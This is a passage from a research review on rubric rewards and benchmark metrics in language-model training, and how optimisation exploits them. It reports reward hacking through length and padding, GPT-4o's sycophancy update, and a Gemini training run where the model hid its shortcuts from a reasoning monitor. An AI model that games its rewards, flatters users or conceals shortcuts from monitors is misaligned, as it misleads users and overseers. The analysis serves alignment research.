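Huang and colleagues give figures for a related problem, which they call the seesaw effect. A model trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy got better at those but lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests. A model trained only on instruction-following rubrics lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers therefore trained a model on instruction-following first and on open-ended tasks later. It gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks but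 still lost 1.9 on one of the instruction-following tests. Adding criteria for one quality can thus make a model worse at another, as the budget models predict.

The best number of criteria also seems to depend on the task. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in the size of the rubric. On expert reasoning tasks, the smallest rubric scored highest, at 72.8, compared with 68.9 for a medium-sized one and 69.9 for a large one. The paper suggests that a small rubric concentrates the reward on logical precision, while tasks that require broad evidence benefit from a larger one.

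### Finer criteria

A developer can also split a broad criterion into several narrow ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this repeatedly. A model writes a first rubric after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model divides it into narrower ones. For example, "Gives sound advice on sleep" might become "recommends a fixed waking time" and "warns against caffeine in the evening". The procedure discards a new criterion if it repeats an existing one or favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejections. On average, rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

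Shen and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers when it used each type of rubric. One test, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The other has about 10,000 pairs ranked by users of Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric given to the judge | JudgeBench | Users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
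| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Repeatedly divided, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Repeatedly divided, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the prompt alone was worse than no rubric, so adding criteria can do harm even before any training. The finer rubrics were clearly better than no rubric, and the sample for users' preferences is large enough to rule out chance. But the procedure filters criteria as well as dividing them, so the division alone doesn't explain the gain. The choice of sample answers mattered more than anything else in the procedure. When all eight answers came from GPT-4o, instead of four each from GPT-4o and Gemini, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%.

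Further division eventually stopped helping. When the search continued until 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. With weights adjusted for overlap it barely changed. The fall is within what chance could produce on 350 pairs, but the theory that Shen and colleagues offer also predicts diminishing returns. Suppose each of m criteria favours the better answer by an average of μ, with noise of standard deviation σ, and the noise in any two criteria correlates at ρ. With equal weights, their result becomes

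chance of choosing the worse answer ≤ exp(−S/2), where S = mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m−1)ρ))

If the criteria are uncorrelated, going from 7 to 20 criteria nearly triples S. If they correlate at 0.2, S rises by only 31%, and at 0.5 by 9%. However many criteria a developer adds, S cannot exceed 1/ρ times its value for a single criterion. The formula assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which may be true of ordinary answers but no longer true once a model trains on the criteria.

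The training results are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 real user prompts. With the finer rubrics, the reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. But each method measured its reward with its own rubric, and a model that exploits its rubric also shows a rising reward. The trained models did better on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and BiGGen Bench, but these also grade answers with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether qualities missing from rubrics got worse.

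*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller and less consistent benefit when it tested the equal-weight version of the method with newer models on nine sets of answer pairs. That version averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. It was 14 points better on reasoning problems but 9 points worse on safety and 5 points worse on difficult chat questions. Splitting criteria may work best when a good answer consists of steps that a judge can check separately.

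Finer criteria can also be arbitrary. *Rubric Dropout* reprints a machine-written rubric for a simple question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires both medical names for the condition to appear at least twice, another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a third requires a numbered list of three anatomical factors. A fourth requires the answer to be brief. Few ordinary answers would meet the first three, so those criteria separate answers well, but most of them would not help a parent who asked the question.

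### What a finer check can find

Even when the criteria are sensible, dividing up the judge's work helps only with some faults. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of deciding whether a reference answer supports another answer fully, partly or not at all. The judge could split the answer into claims and check each against the reference, split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered each one, or judge the answer as a whole using a short general rubric. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on 400 answers in each set.

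| What the judge did | Half the answers incomplete (ASQA) | Half the answers false (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 56.5% | 97.8% |
| Judged it as a whole | 72.0% | 96.8% |
| Split the reference | 93.3% | 97.3% |

When GPT-4.1 checked an incomplete answer claim by claim, it recognised the answer as incomplete only 16% of the time. Every claim in such an answer can be true, and listing them doesn't show what is missing. Splitting the reference into claims instead raised the figure to 87%. Splitting both in one request gave 80.3%.

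A rubric that lists what an answer should mention resembles a reference split into claims. It works well for finding omissions, but it includes no instruction to check the rest of the answer for problems. Zhang's test didn't include answers that cover everything and then add padding or false claims, which rubric training tends to produce. The test also used a strict definition of completeness and answers that Zhang had deliberately made incomplete. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser definition, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it as a whole. So the best way to divide a judgment depends on which fault a developer wants to catch.

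### Criteria of a different kind

In an ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, removing all the criteria that penalise faults left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, so adding such criteria may not fix rubrics that mostly reward content. They suggest that a language model struggles to write useful ones because it has to anticipate the mistakes another model will make. An example from their main medical dataset, about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, supports this. Its only criterion about faults penalises an answer that fails to mention the risks of overcorrection, which in effect rewards the answer for including more content.

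Penalties may work better when someone has already observed the fault. Early in their training runs, Huang and colleagues saw rewards jump without any real improvement. They checked the answers with unusually high scores and found two recurring tricks: praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. In later stages, they gave a score of zero to any answer that did either, whatever its other merits. They report that training then stayed stable for longer, but they don't compare runs with and without the penalty. *Rubric Dropout* notes that *AdvancedIF* similarly adds a fixed set of penalties for known failings to every rubric, and that somebody has to write them.

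A penalty for self-praise stops only self-praise, so other researchers have tried broader criteria. Ryu and colleagues add an objective for precision, which favors answers with little false or unnecessary content. One of their grading scales gives full marks for necessity only if removing any part would noticeably weaken the answer. How much this helps is uncertain, because the results for one of their models depended heavily on the judge's instructions.

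*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the clearest evidence that a broader criterion helps. Adding one item on relevance and scope to rubrics that already had 20 to 30 items raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, so one criterion of a new kind can make a large difference even to a long rubric.

Yu and colleagues change how each criterion is checked. Where possible, a program checks it, for example by counting words or comparing a number. For the other criteria, the judge receives only the material it needs, so irrelevant parts of an answer are less likely to influence it. Both changes reduce judge errors, but neither helps with a quality that no criterion mentions.

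### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that rubrics should concentrate on the best answers. In theory, optimisation quickly moves a model towards high scores, so mistakes in ranking poor answers soon stop mattering. Even with simple selection, the highest-scoring of 16 random answers comes from the top tenth of scores 81% of the time, so the order of the other nine-tenths hardly affects which answer the user sees.

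The method therefore collects strong answers, including ones from other models, and has a language model write criteria that distinguish excellent answers from good ones. *Chasing the Tail* predicts that such criteria will work on unfamiliar answers because a rubric ignores irrelevant features by design. This is an advantage over a reward model that has learnt to score long answers higher, but a rubric also ignores any relevant feature that nobody listed.

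Two papers that propose rival methods have tested this method. Shen and colleagues found almost no gain over an ordinary rubric written after seeing sample answers, at 67.6% against 66.8% on JudgeBench. On users' preferences, the judge did slightly worse with the method than with no rubric. Yang and colleagues found a larger gain, averaging 74.0% over their nine sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. They also used the method in training, with mixed results.

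### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues try to find a rubric's loopholes before a model in training does. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a judge passes the answer on every criterion and a second judge confirms that the fault makes it much worse, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

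In the simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. This fixes the fault the attacker found, but an answer could still give the wrong population and get full marks. The method depends on the attacker finding the faults a model in training would find.

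The repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average over the nine sets, compared with 70.1% for the original ones. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out a complete, deliberately bad answer. The average was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible weaknesses, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric without trying to include a fault.

The improvement required almost no extra criteria. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, far less than under repeated division. But changing criteria does not always improve preference accuracy. When Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to resist exploitation, accuracy stayed the same.

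Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user prompts with each type of rubric. Unlike most studies of rubric repair, they tested the trained models partly with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers without seeing the training rubric. The table shows AlpacaEval results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column estimates what the win rate would be if the competing answers were equally long.

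| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly from the prompt | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| Attacked and repaired | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The last two methods look equally good by raw win rate. Adjusting for length removes about three-quarters of the gain from *Chasing the Tail* and three-fifths of the gain from attack and repair, so much of the apparent improvement came from extra length, even with the repaired rubric. The repaired rubric still did better on every result adjusted for length or style, for all three models.

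Yang and colleagues fairly describe this as indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they did not follow a run over time to see whether quality eventually fell. The same language model also served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so if it can't detect a fault, the fault will be missed in all three roles.

### Adding criteria as training goes on

A rubric that is hard to exploit at the start may become easier to exploit later, because the model changes. The theoretical answer is to keep updating the proxy. Huang and colleagues used a simple version of this when they added penalties to the rubric between stages, after people had read the answers and seen what had gone wrong. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) is part of a line of work that automates these revisions by deriving new criteria from comparisons between answers.

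Yang and colleagues object that methods of this kind learn from whatever answers are available, which may not include any that exploit the rubric. The objection is weaker if the answers come from the model in training, since that model will start to produce exploits by itself. But a person or a model still has to recognise them. If the judge comparing the answers rates an exploit higher, the new criteria may reward it.

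In *Deep Research as Rubric*, the trained model helps to write the next set of rubrics. A model that has learnt superficial tricks can then write rubrics that reward them, and the distortion grows with each round. Returns were best after two or three rounds, and the paper proposes stopping when rewards split towards the extremes. Changing criteria therefore helps only if the changes draw on some judgment that the model hasn't already learnt to satisfy.

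### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes the rubric at every step without any new judgment. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, first trained Qwen3-8B without these changes on RubricHub's medical prompts, which have about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, where both the training judge and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, ending below 29%, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

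Their remedy leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the usual weighted score from the rest, always keeping at least three. All sixteen answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still grades every criterion in one request, so leaving some out of the score requires no extra judging.

On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers training favours, but it makes some advantages less reliable than others. Suppose two answers each beat the same rival by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 4 and the other by meeting four criteria worth 1 each. If every criterion has an even chance of being hidden, each answer keeps an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead disappears half the time, and the second's only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies a single criterion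 therefore earns a much noisier reward than an answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

The experiments compared runs with none, about 30% and about 50% of the criteria hidden. They made the same comparison for science, testing on 368 prompts from ResearchQA. The table gives the reference judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, first at the peak and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

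| Criteria hidden | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | Steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised scores by 1.9 or 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The gains were largest on demanding criteria. In science, answers met 55.9% of the criteria requiring a comparison, up from 41.9%. The training judge's pass rates hardly differed between runs, so they would not have shown the improvement.

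Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the run with half the criteria hidden fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points for the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points better than hiding criteria and continuing. Developers gain more from stopping early if they can run a reference judge every 20 steps or have another good way to tell when to stop, so hiding criteria is most useful when nobody knows where the peak is.

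The medical result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers ran each setting only once, except with the 4-billion-parameter model. In the main results, that model gained 3.0 points in medicine, from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. Differences of 2 points between single runs could therefore easily be chance. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be chance, and smaller models also improved there, by 2 to 5 points.

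In medicine, hiding 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores above the ordinary run, but hiding 60% lowered the score by half a point, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. POW3R, a method that concentrates the reward on criteria where the sampled answers differ, did worse still, scoring 27.0%, the lowest of any run. A criterion on which answers differ may be one that the model is starting to exploit.

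### Why near-duplicates have to go together

The rubric about nursemaid's elbow contains three criteria about the upper age limit in slightly different words. Suppose a model has learnt a stock sentence that satisfies all three. Hiding one of them changes little, because the sentence still earns credit under the other two. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. If exactly 8 of the rubric's 16 criteria are hidden at random, all three are hidden one time in ten.

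*Rubric Dropout* therefore also tests block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. It hides all three criteria about the age limit together about half the time. Block dropout raised the reference judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes, compared with hiding the same share of criteria separately. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge wrongly passed.

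All six comparisons favour block dropout, but the largest advantage is doubtful. It again comes from the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, and it is based only on the later run of each method, 25.9% against 23.1%. The earlier runs had the opposite result, 25.1% against 26.2%. Averaging both runs reduces the advantage from 2.8 points to 0.9. The grouping also relies on similar wording, so it misses differently worded criteria that the same trick satisfies.

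Neither form of dropout can protect a quality that the rubric omits, because every selection from the rubric omits it too. Shan and Shao treat a rubric as one sample from many possible rubrics, so in their terms dropout changes which parts of the sample count but never draws a new one. The tests would not have revealed this limit. The reference judge graded answers to new prompts using criteria the model had never trained on, which is a good check for judge errors, but it never compared whole answers without a rubric. That kind of comparison reversed the result for Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained on rubrics from the same collection.

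### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The studies can be compared by how independently they measured success, but not by the size of their gains, because they used different models and scales.

| Change | Main result | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria instead of essential ones | 34.9% to 37.2% | Physicians' rubrics, same judge as in training |
| Finer criteria, filtered and reweighted | 67.1% to 73.7% of users' preferences predicted | People's choices, before any training |
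| One added criterion on scope | 26.0 to 34.2 | Physicians' criteria, different judge |
| Attack and repair | 30.2% to 33.6%, adjusted for length | Whole answers compared without the training rubric |
| Half the criteria hidden | 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, 50.4% to 57.4% in science | Other rubrics, stronger judge |

The evidence is weakest for adding more criteria of the same kind. It is stronger for adding criteria that target a fault found by reading answers or attacking the rubric, and these repairs needed few extra items. Good evidence in science, and weaker evidence in medicine, suggests that hiding criteria slows the exploitation of judge errors.

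Nobody in these studies trained models on short and long rubrics of the same kind and then asked users which answers they preferred. The optimistic claim that richer signals narrow the loopholes is partly right. Some added criteria close loopholes, but a rubric can triple in length and still leave open the loophole a model will exploit.

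## Released systems: scores compared with what users got

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models trained for research. Companies that run chatbots for millions of people also choose what to measure and train on, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts involve real users, but they are weaker evidence than experiments because a company usually changes several things at once and decides what to disclose.

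### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

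OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal to a weighted total reduces the share of the others. For example, if a new signal gets a quarter of the weight of the only existing one, the existing signal's share falls from 100% to 80%. The model can then raise its total by doing better on the new signal, even if it does slightly worse on the old one. Adding a measure can therefore make a model worse even if the measure is informative on its own, as OpenAI says thumbs-down ratings often are.

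None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. OpenAI changed its mind after two days of monitoring and user feedback on the full release.

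This A/B test had a control group, which most evidence from released systems lacks, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers at the time. Someone whose poor business plan gets high praise may click thumbs-up and find out much later that the praise was undeserved. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User approval is also a proxy for user value, and a model can learn to exploit it as it can a rubric.

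This is one of the better-documented cases of optimisation harming a released model, but the explanation is still OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change, including the thumbs signal, had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI reports no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block releases over qualitative warnings even when A/B results look good. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a mismatch in the opposite direction. The new model did slightly worse on emotional reliance in simulated conversations, though the difference was not statistically significant, while tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate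 the disparity.

### Votes on LMArena

Chatbot Arena's rankings rest on people's votes, which seem closer to user value than a rubric score. But voters notice length and layout at once and may never learn whether an answer was right. In August 2024 the researchers behind the site, which the company LMArena now runs, added style to the formula that turns votes into ratings:

log-odds that answer A wins = strength of model A − strength of model B + β × (difference in style)

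The style terms covered length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and length had the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The estimate comes from ordinary votes, so it can't fully separate the appeal of length from that of the extra information longer answers often contain.

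In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. That rank belonged to an experimental version, which LMArena described as customised to appeal to voters. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd. Outsiders found the gap by comparing the two versions. Optimisation for votes is the likely cause, although Meta did not publish how it had trained the experimental version.

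Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that the ranking favoured large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and objected that a developer could test many versions and publish only the best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's voting data, which a developer can use to train models for the kinds of questions voters ask.

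LMArena replied that its pre-release testing policy was public and open to every developer. It also said that the paper's simulations wrongly treated a developer's variants as equally good. If one variant is better, choosing it improves the product as well as the ranking.

Both arguments are partly right, because the best result reflects both real quality and luck. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would still exceed the true one by about two standard errors on average. Fresh votes on the released model would remove this error, known as regressional Goodhart, but not voters' real preference for a style that serves them badly. The dispute established that developers could choose variants for their leaderboard scores, but not how much worse off users were as a result.

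### Public tests and private ones

A public test can distort developers' work even when no one cheats. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models and a developer then chooses which model to build. Each side knows only some of the tasks that matter to society.

Suppose users need two skills equally, but the evaluator tests only the first. The developer can build a specialist that scores 90 on the first skill and 30 on the second, or a generalist that scores 75 and 70. The specialist ranks higher in the published results, but its average value to users is 60, compared with 72.5 for the generalist. If the evaluator instead tests one skill at random, and the developer thinks either is equally likely, the generalist has the higher expected score.

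Truong and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published test omits any relevant tasks, it can't guarantee the best outcome for society. With a single randomly chosen task, the loss to society is at most

4B × (distance between what the developer expects and what matters)

where B is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. The evaluator doesn't need to know every task, provided that the developer thinks the missing ones might come up. This goes further than hiding a rubric's criteria at random, but it depends on the developer's beliefs, and a developer who guesses correctly that a skill will never be tested has no reason to work on it.

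The benefit also shrinks as the evaluator publishes results. A score based on one task is very noisy. Testing more tasks each round reduces the noise but shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. If there are N possible tasks and developers have seen m results, the loss is at most 4B × m/(m + N), assuming the developer started with accurate beliefs. The loss can never exceed B, so this limit rules nothing out once m reaches a third of N. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of tasks based on outside feedback.

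The experiment uses simulated choices built on an existing benchmark, so it shows how rational developers would respond to such tests, not how companies have behaved.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, unit tests run a program and check its output, so they work like yes/no criteria that a computer can grade without error. A project's maintainers consider more than test results when deciding whether to accept code.

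In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be added to the projects without further work. Four of these had passed all the tests, and METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

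The other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Documentation was inadequate in 75% of the submissions that passed and 89% of those that failed, and formatting was faulty in 75% and 73%. These percentages are very rough because there were so few submissions, but they suggest that, in the theory's terms, documentation and formatting had almost no correlation with the score in this sample.

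METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled study. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that grades code by unit tests.

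The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes this time, so their decisions are partly a matter of taste or chance. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. The approval rates averaged 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

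Maintainers rejected some of the code because it had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected other code because it broke something else or did not solve the problem, so passing the tests did not guarantee that the code worked. For 27 issues, maintainers also reviewed code that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted it for only one.

The study doesn't show that training caused the gap. METR suggested in 2025 that models might do better at whatever a program can check, because developers use such checks as rewards. This is plausible, but unit tests would miss poor style even if no model had been trained to pass them. If optimisation were causing the gap, the gap should grow over time. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but that estimate is uncertain and falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading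 model of each period is counted. The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which suggests developers can close part of the gap.

The study also didn't compare people and AI on equal terms, because human programmers normally revise their code after a review and the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR concludes that passing 60% of the benchmark's tests doesn't mean resolving 60% of a project's problems.

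A randomised trial gave METR a reason to look for such a gap. In the trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI in early 2025, although the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. The trial is stronger evidence that benchmark scores overstated usefulness at the time than reviews of finished code are, because it had a control group and measured an outcome that matters to users. But it doesn't show why the developers slowed down, and the faults that maintainers found can explain only part of the slowdown.

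### Longer answers on HealthBench

In 2026 OpenAI corrected its own rubric benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy HealthBench's positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful. OpenAI therefore started to report scores adjusted for length:

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

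The length correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and adds points to a shorter one. OpenAI estimated the penalty for length by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The correction reverses part of the ranking.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
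| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. The original scores show OpenAI's models getting worse at health questions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, while the adjusted scores show them improving.

OpenAI doesn't say why GPT-5.1 wrote so much. Training on rubrics may be the cause, since it greatly lengthened answers in laboratory experiments. One result suggests that GPT-5.1's answers were not as bad as those of the small medical models. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians had agreed on, the same kind on which the small models' scores collapsed. Its length penalty is just 0.20 points per 500 characters, and GPT-5.1's adjusted score of 95.0 is within the other four models' range of 94.4 to 96.3. However, with scores so close to the maximum,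 the test may not detect moderate differences.

OpenAI's method is closer to an experiment than LMArena's correction for style, because it compares the same models at different lengths. But a model that writes more also adds content, some of it useful. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about its own correction, which is based on concise, default and detailed answers from two models. When applied to ten models, the correction left the leader unchanged on standardised cases but moved Kimi-K3 into second place, ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. The paper treats the adjusted scores as a check on how sensitive the ranking is, and says they don't remove the influence of length.

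The length adjustment matters even more for some models from other developers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports an adjusted HealthBench Hard score of 25.3 for the medical model KMed-31B, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. Reversing the formula gives original scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the adjustment and 16 points behind after it. The size of the penalty is based on OpenAI's own models and may not suit a model that uses its extra length differently.

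Developers have already begun to optimise the adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that answers medical questions. It was tested on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians with a smaller length penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters. The developers found that very short answers scored worst because they left out required content. They then instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. That reduction is worth 4.7 points even if the answers meet the same criteria as before. Because the formula rewards any cut that doesn't lose criteria, the higher score doesn't show that clinicians prefer the shorter answers, though they may well do so.

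### Right answers, wrong answers and guesses

Tests of factual knowledge often leave out something simpler, the difference between a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a test counts only correct answers, both score zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows their scores when each wrong answer loses a point.

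| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and declining to answer earns 0. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. On average, a model then gains from answering only if its probability of being right is greater than t.

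Accuracy scores reward guessing, but the comparison doesn't prove that they caused o4-mini's guessing, because the two models differ in many other ways. Rubrics that mostly reward content create a similar incentive, because a model that is unsure which of three drugs a criterion requires can meet it by naming all three.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 this rate still differed widely between leading models, even between models with the same overall score. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, when Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it tied with GPT-6 Astra on the firm's composite index of several benchmarks, but Argon's guessing rate was 15% and Astra's was 54%.

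The guessing rate can mislead by itself too. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero and is useless. The rate also leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a model with a lower rate can make more mistakes overall. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half the rest has a guessing rate of 50% and makes mistakes on 15% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrong on a quarter of the rest has a guessing rate of 25% but makes mistakes on 20% of all questions.

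For long answers, the result also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Compared with GPT-5.4, individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but answers contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. Suppose a model makes ten claims per answer and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 40% of its answers will contain an error. If the model halves its error rate per claim but makes twice as many claims, about 40% of its answers will still contain an error. The improvement helps a user who checks each claim, but does little for one who needs the whole answer to be right.

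### A penalty that changed what a model admitted

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a measure improved while the behaviour behind it got worse (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run did not contribute to any released model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning.

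During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the drop in hacking terms and concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

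If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with the number taken silently rising from 11 to about 46 and the number taken openly falling only from 89 to about 80. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover the same cases, but it suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from a change in what the model wrote.

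Optimisation is a more certain cause here than in most field cases, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run whose penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. But the comparison covers only two small runs, and larger models might respond differently. A rubric creates a similar risk if it penalises an answer for admitting a fault, such as an untested assumption, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission.

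### When other measures agree with the score

Scores sometimes improve along with other signs of quality. On length-adjusted HealthBench Professional, the free ChatGPT model GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, up from 32.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the new model's above those of older models and above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. It also reports that, in automated monitoring of real health conversations, the share of responses with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months.

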